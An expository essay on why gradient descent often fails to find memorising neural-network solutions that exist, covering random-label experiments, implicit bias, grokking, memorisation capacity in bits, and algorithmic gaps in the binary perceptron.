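# Representable versus selected solutions: why gradient descent can miss a memorising network that exists

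## What it means to represent, reach and select a solution

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given the pixel values of a photograph, for instance, it might return a score for each of ten possible labels. A training algorithm starts with random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs match the known answers for a collection of examples, called the training set.

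A big enough network can store the answers to its training examples one at a time, like a lookup table, which is useless for any example it does not contain. Yet after ordinary training, such networks often work well on examples outside the training set. Some setting of the weights would have made the network a lookup table, but training ended at a different setting. An explanation must distinguish three claims: that the memorising setting exists, that training can find it, and that training does find it when another setting also fits the training examples.

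### Training and its measurements

The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the right answers over the whole training set, for example as the sum of the squared errors. Gradient descent is the standard way to lower it. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. The update replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of weights, L is the loss and η, the step size or learning rate, is a small positive number. Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

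Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network gets right. Test accuracy, which some papers call validation accuracy, is the share it gets right among examples held back from training. A memorising solution is a setting of the weights that fits the training examples one by one and does not carry over to new ones. A generalising solution fits them through a rule that also holds for new examples. Both can have perfect training accuracy, so only test accuracy distinguishes them. Real networks often fall between the two.

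Training has to select among solutions because most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples, often far more. Many settings of the weights then fit the data, but Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that most of these generalise badly. Engineers can influence the selection explicitly, most often through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights.

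### Networks that can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether networks that generalise well do so because they cannot memorise. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. A frog might now be labelled "truck". Because no rule connected the pictures to the labels any more, a network could fit the set only by memorising each example. They then trained the same networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels.

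A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, had about 1.65 million weights. Trained on the true labels without weight decay or altered copies of the pictures, it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. On random labels it also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes gives. Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has well over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without retuning.

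Training has fitted these networks to arbitrary random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that this rules out one explanation of good test accuracy, namely that training can reach only a small, simple subset of the functions the architecture can represent. Classical statistics would predict good test accuracy if that were so, but such a subset could not include fits to arbitrary random labels. The networks must therefore avoid memorising the true labels for some reason other than being unable to reach a memorising solution.

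Zhang and colleagues also proved an existence result that involves no training. Take any n distinct examples, each a list of d numbers. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any n outputs for them. The construction goes like this:

- The first d weights turn each example into a single number, with no two examples sharing a number, so that the examples stand in order along a line.
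- Another n weights set thresholds. Each hidden unit outputs zero up to its threshold and then rises in a straight line, and one threshold sits just before each example.
- The last n weights set how much each unit contributes to the output. The first unit's weight makes the first example right. The second unit outputs zero on the first example, so its weight can correct the second example without disturbing the first, and so on to the end.

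For the 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 experiment, each cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, that comes to 102,352 weights, and the resulting network works as a lookup table.

### Three claims of increasing strength

A solution is *representable* if some setting of the network's weights implements it, whether or not training can find that setting. The construction just described shows only that such a setting exists.

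A solution is *reachable* if a given training procedure finds it within a given budget when no other solution competes with it. Random labels leave no rule to learn that could compete with memorisation, so the Inception run on random labels tests reachability. Reachability depends on the procedure. In the same experiments, AlexNet, an older image network, fitted 99.82% of the random labels without weight decay, but training failed to converge with weight decay, even though the memorising weights still existed. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* that even without weight decay, standard training often fits far fewer examples than a network has weights.

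A solution is *selected* if training produces it when several solutions fit the data. On the true labels, the Inception network could have fit the training data either by memorising it or in a way that generalises, and training produced a solution that classified 85.75% of new pictures correctly.

A solution that training reaches must be representable, and if training selects a solution over alternatives, it could presumably also reach that solution without them. The converses do not hold. AlexNet with weight decay could represent a memorising solution, but training did not reach one. Judging by the random-label run, Inception could have reached a memorising solution on the true labels, but training did not select it.

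That last step is weak because weights that memorise a random labelling do not fit the true one, so the experiment shows only that training can memorise that many labels. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) give more direct evidence in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They trained ResNet18, another image network, on randomly labelled copies of the CIFAR-10 pictures, then continued from those weights with the true labels. Plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels and 56.0% test accuracy, compared with 100% and 84.8% from an ordinary random start. So some weights fit the true labels perfectly but generalise poorly, and the same algorithm can reach them from a different starting point. The network had not purely memorised, though, since guessing would give 10% test accuracy. When the researchers added weight decay and altered copies of the pictures, test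 accuracy was nearly the same from both starts, at 94.7% from the random start and 94.2% from the weights trained on random labels.

### A model with two weights

A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why the starting point matters. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example has input (1, 2) and target output 5, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly. These solutions (w₁, w₂) form a line that includes (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0).

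Let e be the error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, and let the loss be e²/2. Increasing w₁ by some amount increases the output by the same amount, and increasing w₂ by that amount increases the output by twice as much, because the weights multiply the inputs 1 and 2. The gradient is therefore e × (1, 2), and each step of gradient descent subtracts ηe × (1, 2) from the weights. With η = 0.1, two runs from different starting points go as follows.

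| Step | Weights, starting at (0, 0) | Weights, starting at (4, −2) | Output in both runs | Error in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (4, −2) | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | (4.5, −1) | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | (4.75, −0.5) | 3.75 | −1.25 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | (4.875, −0.25) | 4.375 | −0.625 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 |

The error halves at every step, and the two runs have the same loss throughout. But on the new input (1, 0), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 5.

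The updates move the weights only along the input because moving them at right angles to it does not change the error. A shift of (2, −1), which is at right angles to the input, changes the output by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The gradient therefore has no component in that direction, and the quantity 2w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value for the whole run. That value is 0 when the weights start at (0, 0) and 10 when they start at (4, −2). Each value corresponds to one point on the line of perfect fits.

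The input direction is also perpendicular to that line, so gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to where it began. Vardi gives this as the general rule for linear regression. With many training examples, each update is a combination of all the inputs, and a run from zero ends at the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

Every point on the line is representable, and training from (0, 0) selects (1, 2). The point (5, 0) is also reachable from (0, 0), although training on the single example doesn't select it. If we add a second training example, with input (1, 0) and answer 5, then (5, 0) becomes the only pair that fits both examples, and gradient descent from (0, 0) converges to it.

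### Implicit bias

The loss in the two-weight model is zero all along the line, so it does not determine which point training reaches. That depends on an *implicit bias*, a preference among equally well-fitting solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than the objective. The procedure includes the starting point and the way the model expresses its weights. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses the same input, (1, 2), but writes each weight as the square of another number and applies gradient descent to those numbers. When the required output is 5 and the starting values are equal and very close to zero, the weights end near (0, 2.5) instead of (1, 2). Weights near zero move slowly when expressed this way, so the weight with the larger input grows faster and produces nearly all of the output.

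An implicit bias need not be a good one, as Zhao also warns. The single training example is consistent with both "the first number plus twice the second" and "five times the first number". The solution (1, 2) generalises only if the example came from the first rule, and (5, 0) only if it came from the second.

The hand calculation is also limited because, in a deep network, the weights of one layer change what the next layer receives, and the directions open to the updates shift during training. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a fundamental difference from linear models even for networks of one or two ReLU units, the threshold units described above. The idea that gradient descent steers large networks towards simple solutions is still a "popular hypothesis", according to *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear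 Diagonal Networks* (2026).

### Selected first and selected finally

Training does not always stop at the first perfect fit. In the two-weight model it does, because the gradient is zero everywhere on the line. If a little weight decay is added, it keeps pulling the weights towards zero while the loss keeps them close to the line, so a run that had reached (5, 0) moves slowly along the line towards (1, 2). A claim about which solution training selected then has to specify a time. This run selects (5, 0) first and ends close to (1, 2).

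Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, trained a model on the single sum 1 + 1 = 2, starting from weights of (−1, 1). Within about ten steps the weights were near (0, 2), which gets that sum right and most others wrong. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moved them to about (1, 1), the weights for addition. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a general version of this result for very small weight decay, under some smoothness conditions. The weights first follow the path they would have taken without decay, which leads them to a set of solutions. After a time inversely proportional to the strength of the decay, they drift within that set towards solutions with smaller weights. The theorem doesn't cover test accuracy, and whether that improves during the drift depends on whether smaller weights suit the task.

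In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave that name to generalisation that arrives clearly after a network has fitted its training set. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of the table for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap around at 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half of the table took close to a million steps to reach that level. That run used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only cause of such delays, though it helped generalisation a great deal in other runs.

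In a network that groks, gradient descent selects the memorising solution first and the generalising one later. In a network whose test accuracy climbs together with its training accuracy, the generalising solution comes first, and the memorising one may never appear even if the network has ample room for it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found small transformers that behave this way on modular division. A network that is too small cannot hold the memorised table, and a much larger one may memorise it before learning to divide. The remaining question is how far the size at which memorising becomes possible is from the size at which it happens.

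## How large a network must be to hold a memorised training set

Modular division with the prime 113 has 113 × 112 = 12,656 problems, because the divisor cannot be zero. Song and Ye trained small transformers on a random half of these, 6,328 in all. How many weights would a network need to store those 6,328 answers one by one?

Mathematicians estimate how large a network must be by showing how to choose weights that memorise any training set of a given size. Experimenters train networks on random labels and measure how much the networks store. For large training sets, the networks constructed in proofs are far smaller than the trained ones, partly because their weights can be much more precise than the 32-bit numbers used in ordinary training.

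### Memorising networks on paper

The lookup construction of Zhang and colleagues needs one hidden unit per example. In *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) showed that with a second hidden layer, the number of units only has to grow with the square root of the number of examples. For any N distinct inputs, each paired with one number, two hidden layers of about 2√N ReLU units each can return all N numbers exactly. For 6,328 examples, that is about 320 units in total. Each unit has to serve many examples, so Yun and colleagues chose weights that give every example its own pattern of active units.

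This uses fewer units than the lookup construction but more weights. Every unit in one hidden layer connects to every unit in the other, which alone takes 2√N × 2√N = 4N weights. The lookup construction needs only about 2N weights for a large training set, because all its hidden units share the same input weights.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, brought the number of weights itself down to about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their network is only 12 units wide but about √N layers deep, and it works in three stages:

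1. The opening layers turn each example into a single number, as in the lookup construction. They space these numbers at least 2 apart, so that no two share the same whole-number part.
2. The next layers divide the line of numbers into blocks. For each block, the weights contain two very long integers. One strings together the positions of the block's examples in binary, and the other strings together their labels in the same order. Given an input, this stage passes on the two integers for its block.
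3. The remaining layers read through the integer of positions, a few digits at a time. Where the digits match the input, the network outputs the digits at the corresponding place in the integer of labels.

Suppose a block has three examples with labels 5, 2 and 7. In binary these are 101, 010 and 111, which together make 101010111, or 343. A single weight of 343 holds all three labels. The network reads the digits with a function whose graph is a triangle, which a few ReLU units can compute. Feeding the output into another copy of the function doubles the number of triangles, so each added copy lets the network read one more binary digit.

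The proof assumes that the inputs have limited size and are some minimum distance apart. An older theorem shows that without an assumption of this kind, the network needs a number of weights proportional to N. Under the proof's assumptions, √N weights is close to the fewest possible, because a ReLU network with W weights can produce every yes/no labelling of at most about W² points. Being able to fit every labelling of N points therefore takes at least about √N weights.

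### Where the labels go

For 6,328 examples, the construction needs thousands of weights, far more than the square root of about 80, because the network is 12 units wide and several hundred layers deep. It saves weights only on much larger training sets. It also needs weights with many more digits than usual. It divides the examples into roughly 280 blocks of about 22 each and stores the labels of each block in a single integer. Each label takes seven binary digits, so the integer has about 154, compared with 32 for an ordinary weight.

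Vardi and colleagues proved that to memorise N examples with N^(1−ε) weights, where ε lies between 0 and ½, a network needs about N^ε bits in each weight. The two quantities multiply to N, so a network with fewer weights needs proportionally more bits in each. A counting argument shows why. A network with W weights of B bits each has at most 2^(WB) different settings, and N yes/no labels can come in 2^N combinations. To have a setting for every combination, the network needs WB to be at least N.

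Depth also matters, because the network reads the digits in sequence. With only L layers, the construction by Vardi and colleagues needs about N/L weights, again ignoring logarithms. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) works out the trade-off in more detail. Its network reads several examples of a block side by side, which requires more width but fewer layers. For inputs that are not too close together, width times depth has to be on the order of √N. The number of weights is roughly the width squared times the depth, so doubling the width and halving the depth roughly doubles the number of weights. For inputs extremely close together, extra depth no longer helps, and the number of weights has to grow in proportion to N.

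Song and Ye's transformers, with two blocks of layers and 32-bit weights, lack the depth and precision that these constructions use. The theorems also concern plain ReLU networks, not transformers, so they can't give the threshold for modular division.

The constructions also don't show whether training would find such weights. Yun and colleagues proved that if SGD starts close to a memorising solution, it quickly reaches a much lower loss without moving more than twice its initial distance from that solution. They could not rule out that it diverges or oscillates after that point. Vardi and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether gradient descent can converge to a memorising solution in a network with far fewer weights than examples. Some simpler models have memorising solutions that no known efficient algorithm finds.

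### Counting stored bits

Researchers measure in bits how much a trained network holds. Specifying one of V equally likely labels takes log₂ V bits. Song and Ye's networks output one of 115 symbols (the numbers 0 to 112 and the signs for division and equality), so each label takes log₂ 115 = 6.85 bits.

The network gives a probability to each possible label. If the correct label gets probability q, the example contributes log₂ V + log₂ q bits. A blind guess has q = 1/115 and contributes nothing. Complete certainty in the right answer contributes the full 6.85 bits, and a probability of one half contributes 5.85. If q is below 1/115, the contribution is negative, and it has no lower limit. *Total memorisation*, M_T, is the sum over the training set:

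M_T = Σᵢ (log₂ V + log₂ qᵢ)

With random labels, a network can raise this sum only by storing them. Its capacity is the highest total memorisation that training achieves on a random-label training set of any size.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) made this measurement in *How much do language models memorize?*, using networks built like GPT-2, an early language model, with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each training example was a sequence of 64 symbols drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. At 11 bits per symbol, each sequence held 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers trained each network on each collection of sequences for a million steps, and repeated this with five random seeds.

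The networks stored small collections in full. As the collections grew, the stored amount levelled off at a value nearly proportional to the number of parameters. On average, the networks held 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the bits per weight raised capacity by only 9%. A construction like that of Vardi and colleagues would use the extra bits to store labels, but these trained networks left most of them unused.

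Song and Ye adapted the method to single labels. They used six very small transformers with widths from 10 to 22, where width is how many numbers represent each symbol inside the network. By their formula for model size, these have about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Each example was a random string of four symbols with a random fifth symbol as its label. They trained each model on eight dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 9,300 examples, with two random seeds per combination, for a total of 96 runs.

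For each width and seed, they took the most that the network stored across the eight sizes, then averaged the two seeds. A straight line fits the six results almost perfectly:

capacity ≈ 0.785 × P + 625 bits,

where P is the number of parameters. The slope, 0.785 bits per parameter, has a 95% interval of 0.766 to 0.825. That interval covers only the chosen widths and seeds, and would not show how a different optimiser or much larger networks behave.

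### The threshold for modular division

Song and Ye treat the answers as if they were random labels. The 6,328 answers then take 6,328 × 6.85, or about 43,300 bits. Call this number K, and the slope C. The *capacity fraction* compares the bits to store with the estimated capacity:

f = K / (C × P)

A network at f = 0.5 would need half its estimated capacity for the training labels. The threshold P_mem is the number of parameters at which f = 1:

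P_mem = K / C ≈ 43,300 / 0.785 ≈ 55,200 parameters

By the size formula, a transformer with P_mem parameters has width 38. The calculation leaves out the constant 625, which would lower the result by less than 2%. A more important limitation is that P_mem is more than two and a half times the size of the largest network in the capacity experiment, which had about 20,700 parameters. The estimate therefore depends on the straight line continuing well beyond the measurements.

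The result depends heavily on the constant:

| Bits per parameter | Source of the figure | Parameters needed for 43,300 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.785 | Small transformers trained on random single labels | about 55,200 |
| 3.51 | GPT-2-style networks with 16-bit weights | about 12,300 |
| 3.83 | GPT-2-style networks with 32-bit weights | about 11,300 |
| 32 | Every bit of every 32-bit weight | about 1,350 |

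The constant that Morris and colleagues found for 32-bit weights lowers the threshold to about a fifth of P_mem. But Song and Ye measured a transformer of nearly that size, with width 16 and 11,952 parameters, and their line puts its capacity at about 10,000 bits, less than a quarter of what the division table needs. So the larger constant does not describe these transformers under this training procedure.

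Several differences could explain the gap. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, which opposes the large weights that storage may need, and dropout, which switches off a random fifth of certain internal signals at each training step. Their runs lasted at most about 95,000 updates, compared with a million for Morris and colleagues. The tasks also differ in what counts towards the total, which is every symbol of a sequence for the GPT-2-style networks but only the label for the small transformers. The small transformers also have to tell the random inputs apart, although this does not count towards their total. Neither paper separates these possible causes.

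### Why the true threshold may be lower

All these capacities were measured by training networks. Morris and colleagues point out that gradient descent may miss the best weights, so their experiments give only a lower bound on capacity. They saw some sign of this on the largest collections, where one network had stored less by the end of training than it had on smaller ones, and they expected longer training to raise the amount. Song and Ye likewise describe their figures as what the networks stored, not as an upper limit for the architecture.

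P_mem therefore estimates how large a network must be for one training procedure to reach a memorising solution. A much smaller network may be able to represent one. The lookup construction shows that this is at least possible for other architectures. If its inputs are the two numbers in each division problem, it needs 2 × 6,328 + 2 = 12,658 weights, less than a quarter of P_mem, although it assumes exact arithmetic.

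A network with 32-bit weights needs at least about 1,350 of them to be able to hold any possible labelling of the 6,328 problems, because fewer weights would have fewer possible settings than there are labellings. This minimum does not apply to a network that only has to hold one particular labelling. The division table follows a short rule, so a network that uses the rule does not need to store the 43,300 bits that an arbitrary labelling requires.

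P_mem can also be too low an estimate of the network size needed for training to fit the labels. A network may memorise the most in total by partly learning a large training set, which is easier than getting nearly every label of a smaller one right. In separate runs on random labels, Song and Ye's networks reached 99% training accuracy within 5,000 epochs only at capacity fractions up to about 0.51. For the prime 113, that means networks at least about twice the size of P_mem. A network at P_mem should have room for the labels by this estimate, but 5,000 epochs may well be too few for it to fit them.

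Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples that a network can fit perfectly after training. They trained a network on a small sample and, if it got every example right, restarted from random weights on a larger sample. When a network failed, they tried three more seeds before accepting the result. They also checked that each run had reached a minimum of the loss, to rule out stopping too early.

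They used this measure to find that trained networks often fit far fewer examples than they have weights. With random labels, the number of examples a network could fit grew roughly in proportion to its number of weights, as in the later measurements in bits. Much of this work used pictures in ten classes. A random label then takes 3.3 bits, so one example per weight would be 3.3 bits per weight. Song and Ye's constant is equivalent to about one label for every nine weights.

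Effective model complexity also varies with the architecture and the labels. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture, fitted more random labels per weight than fully connected networks did. With the true labels, convolutional networks could fit more pictures than they had weights. A training set whose labels follow a pattern can thus be much easier to fit than one of the same size with random labels.

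### Targets that no width can fit

Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, studied a network that, unlike those discussed so far, cannot always store more when it is made larger. They represented the numbers from 0 to 96 as complex numbers placed around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that multiplying two of them adds the original numbers modulo 97. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the two complex inputs, x₁ and x₂, and raises it to a fixed power k. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units.

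If k = 2, a hidden unit with weights u and v computes

(ux₁ + vx₂)² = u²x₁² + 2uv·x₁x₂ + v²x₂².

However many such units the network has, their sum is a linear combination of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The product x₁x₂ is the position of a + b, so this network can represent addition. The rule a + 2b would need x₁x₂², which these units cannot produce.

For non-negative m and n that sum to less than 97, the network can represent ma + nb if and only if m + n = k. It cannot represent multiplication, ab, for any k below 97.

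The network also cannot memorise an unsuitable target one example at a time, because it has only k + 1 multipliers to adjust and the training set had about 3,760 examples. Kam and colleagues proved that for almost any random choice of training examples, the training loss stays above a positive bound that does not depend on the width.

They tested the prediction on 39 tasks, with powers from 2 to 6 and three seeds for each combination. The theory predicted failure in 510 of the 585 runs, and none of those fitted the training set. It predicted success in the other 75, and 74 succeeded, with training and test accuracy rising almost together. The other run reached zero loss when the researchers trained it for longer. No run memorised its training set without generalising. An ordinary ReLU network with 256 hidden units fitted the training set on all 39 tasks, so the architecture, not the tasks,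 prevented memorisation.

The limit became much looser when the network could learn how to represent the input numbers instead of having them fixed on a circle. It then learned 38 of the 39 tasks at every power, and only ab still failed. The network's table of outputs is always a sum of at most k + 1 products, each combining a function of a with a function of b, but the table for ab needs 97 such products.

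Kam and colleagues also looked for the same kind of failure in an ordinary ReLU network. They trained it on addition modulo 97 and forced all its information through a bottleneck of d numbers. With d = 1 or 2, training accuracy stayed at chance, which they attribute to the bottleneck being too narrow for the network to fit its training data. With d = 4 or 8, the network memorised the training set but did not generalise within 50,000 steps. With d = 16 or more, it grokked, and the grokking delay fell from 15,000 steps at d = 16 to about 5,000 at d = 128.

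But two numbers are enough for addition. The bottleneck can carry s = a + b and the constant 1. Two ReLU units then compute max(0, s − 96) and max(0, s − 97), whose difference is 0 for sums up to 96 and 1 for larger ones. Subtracting 97 times this difference from s gives the correct answer, r = s mod 97. The network can then give each possible answer c the score 2cr − c², which is highest at c = r. Weights that fit the whole training set therefore exist at d = 2, but training did not reach them. Strong weight decay during training may be part of the reason, because some of these weights are in the thousands.

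## Memorising solutions that exist but that no known efficient algorithm finds

Nobody has established why training missed the weights that fit modular addition through a bottleneck of two numbers. The binary perceptron, a network with one output and no hidden layer, is simple enough for mathematicians to prove how many random labels its weights can fit and how many certain kinds of algorithm can fit, which is a smaller number.

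### One-bit weights and random labels

A binary perceptron has N weights, each either +1 or −1. It multiplies each of N input numbers by its weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the total. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of the task the storage problem. Its M training inputs are lists of random numbers, and each label is plus or minus by coin flip, so there is no rule to learn and every solution is a memorising one.

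Reversing the sign of every number in the inputs labelled minus turns all the labels into plus and leaves the inputs just as random. Each example then becomes one constraint on the weights w:

g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + g_N w_N ≥ κ√N,

where the g's are the example's input numbers and κ is a margin, zero in the ordinary case. The load α = M/N is the number of examples per weight.

The *storage capacity* is the load up to which a solution almost certainly exists when N is large. The counting argument for memorising networks gives an upper limit of 1, because N one-bit weights have only 2^N settings. The true value at zero margin is 0.833, so a perceptron with 1,000 weights can fit about 833 random labels. Krauth and Mézard predicted this value in 1989 with a non-rigorous method from physics, and mathematicians completed the proof in 2026.

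### How far algorithms get

An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of N. For the standard version at zero margin, the main results are:

| Load α | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | An efficient algorithm provably works below this load (1998) |
| 0.1 | An efficient algorithm provably works up to this load (2025) |
| 0.327 | An efficient algorithm provably works below this load (2026) |
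| 0.74 to 0.77 | The best practical algorithms stop working in simulations |
| 0.833 | Solutions stop existing |

*Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2025) gives the figure of 0.1. *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) more than triples it with an algorithm that sets the weights one at a time and never revises them. The algorithm keeps a running total for each example. It uses the M input numbers that each new weight multiplies to choose a sign that pushes the totals in the required direction.

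Each weight's sign affects all M totals at once, so the more examples there are per weight, the less it can push each total. The largest average squared push available per example is 2/(πα) in suitable units. Let E be the smallest average squared push that can bring a random walk above zero by the end. Jo and Lee proved that algorithms that fix the weights in sequence work up to exactly α = 2/(πE), and a computer-assisted calculation placed E between 1.736 and 1.944. The threshold therefore lies between 0.327 and 0.367, and no such algorithm can reliably find solutions above it.

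The practical algorithms can memorise more examples, but their success has not been proved. Most use message passing, which repeatedly re-estimates how likely each weight is to be +1. Li and colleagues put the limit of these algorithms at about 0.74 examples per weight, and Stojnic's *Binary perceptron computational gap* (2025) puts it at 0.75 to 0.77. With 1,000 weights and between roughly 770 and 833 examples, solutions exist but no known efficient algorithm finds them. Li and colleagues caution that better algorithms might still close this gap.

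In the *symmetric* binary perceptron, each total has to lie between −κ√N and κ√N. If p is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −κ and κ, a given setting of the weights satisfies all M constraints with probability p^M. The average number of solutions is then 2^N × p^M, which drops below one when α exceeds −1/log₂ p. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, give this threshold as the exact capacity. For κ = 1, it is about 1.816. Stojnic (2026), in *Ultrametric OGP*, predicts that efficient algorithms stop finding solutions at 1.59 to 1.60.

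The gap is far larger for small κ. At κ = 0.01, solutions exist once there are about 7 weights per constraint, but a bound in *Online Discrepancy for Sub-Exponential Product Distributions via Regularization* (2026) implies that an algorithm that fixes weights in sequence needs more than 2,500 per constraint. The best algorithm with a proven guarantee for small κ is of this type and needs on the order of 1/κ² weights per constraint.

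### Why typical solutions are isolated

Checking whether a given setting satisfies every constraint is quick, but 1,000 weights have 2^1000 settings. An algorithm needs some way to tell that it is getting closer to a solution, and most solutions offer little help because they have no other solutions near them. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, explain why. At zero margin, the argument runs as follows:

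1. The M totals are typically about √N in size. Roughly one in √N of them is therefore within a distance of about 1 from zero. Because M is proportional to N, a solution has on the order of √N constraints that it only just satisfies.
2. Reversing one weight changes every total by an amount of about 1. Each of the barely satisfied constraints then has a fixed chance of failing.
3. The new setting is a solution only if all of them survive, which has a probability of about e^(−c√N) for some positive constant c.
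4. Reversing k weights changes the totals by about √k and puts about √(kN) constraints at risk. There are more ways to choose k weights than to choose one, but as long as k is a small enough fraction of N, the falling chance of survival outweighs the extra choices.

Gong and Li proved that at every positive load, all but a vanishing fraction of solutions are more than δN reversals away from any other solution, where δ is a positive constant that depends on the load. Physicists had predicted this for the standard version decades earlier, but previous proofs covered only symmetric versions.

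### Rare clusters

Even if nearly all solutions are isolated at every load, algorithms succeed at low loads, apparently because they find unusual solutions. Physicists proposed in 2015 that an exponentially small share of the solutions lies in large, well-connected clusters, and that efficient algorithms end up there. Abbe, Li and Sly later proved that at low loads a cluster stretches almost all the way across the space of settings. An algorithm can move through this cluster by reversing one weight at a time, and they gave an efficient algorithm that finds solutions in it.

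Two results from 2026 support the other half of the proposal, that algorithms miss the isolated solutions. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, studied stable algorithms, whose output changes only a little when the input numbers change slightly. Suppose such an algorithm reliably found isolated solutions. After a slight random change in the data, its output would barely move, and there would again have to be exactly one solution nearby. But the change makes the number of nearby solutions vary, so it cannot reliably be one. They show that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If a stable algorithm finds some solution with probability close to 1, the chance that this solution is isolated is close to zero.

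Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, proved a stronger result for algorithms that fix the weights in sequence, including Jo and Lee's. Once such an algorithm has set all but the last few weights, at most one way of setting the rest can give an isolated solution, because two solutions that differed only in those weights would be too close together to be isolated. The algorithm would have to get every remaining sign right without seeing the inputs for later weights. Its probability of success tends to zero as N grows, even with unlimited computing time.

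### The overlap gap property

Typical solutions are isolated at every load, so their isolation does not explain why algorithms stop finding solutions at a particular one. The leading candidate explanation concerns how far apart solutions can be. The *overlap* of two settings of the weights is the sum of the products of their corresponding weights, divided by N. It is 1 if the settings are identical and 0 if they differ in half of the weights.

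In its simplest form, the *overlap gap property* holds if no two solutions have an overlap in some intermediate range, so any two are either close together or far apart. Benedetti and colleagues define the general version for groups of m solutions. It holds if there is a range of overlaps, from q to q + ε, such that the probability of finding m solutions whose pairwise overlaps all lie in that range tends to zero as N grows.

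The simplest version of the argument rules out stable algorithms as follows. We change a random dataset into an unrelated one in many small steps, running the algorithm after each step. At first, the output is the original solution, so their overlap is 1. The final dataset's solutions are far from the original one. A stable algorithm's output moves only a little at each step, so at some step its overlap with the original solution must fall inside the forbidden range. If the gap also holds between solutions of different datasets along the way, that output can't be a solution, so the algorithm must fail on some of these datasets.

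Gamarnik and colleagues proved that, for small κ, the symmetric perceptron has the general property at loads above a constant times κ² log₂(1/κ), and that stable algorithms fail there. Known algorithms work at loads up to a constant times κ², so the two limits differ only by a logarithmic factor. At κ = 1, they showed a gap for pairs of solutions at loads above 1.71 and for triples above 1.667. Stojnic found a gap above 1.6219 for solutions arranged in a branching tree.

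For various random problems, stable algorithms include low-degree polynomials, some forms of message passing, and Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) uses a branching form of the property to find exact limits for a related class that also contains general gradient-based methods. Its theorem concerns maximising a continuous score over the constraints rather than satisfying all of them, and nobody has yet turned it into a threshold for the standard perceptron at zero margin.

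### Limits of the explanation

Some problems with an overlap gap can still be solved efficiently. Systems of random equations in binary arithmetic can have widely separated solutions, yet ordinary elimination solves them quickly. Researchers tended to treat this as an exception because elimination relies on the equations' special algebraic structure. But Stojnic also cites a shortest-path problem that has the gap and an efficient algorithm. For the symmetric perceptron with small κ, there is some evidence of a limit on all efficient algorithms. According to Benedetti and colleagues, the known algorithm is the best possible up to logarithmic factors if a standard problem about finding short vectors in lattices is hard in the worst case. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

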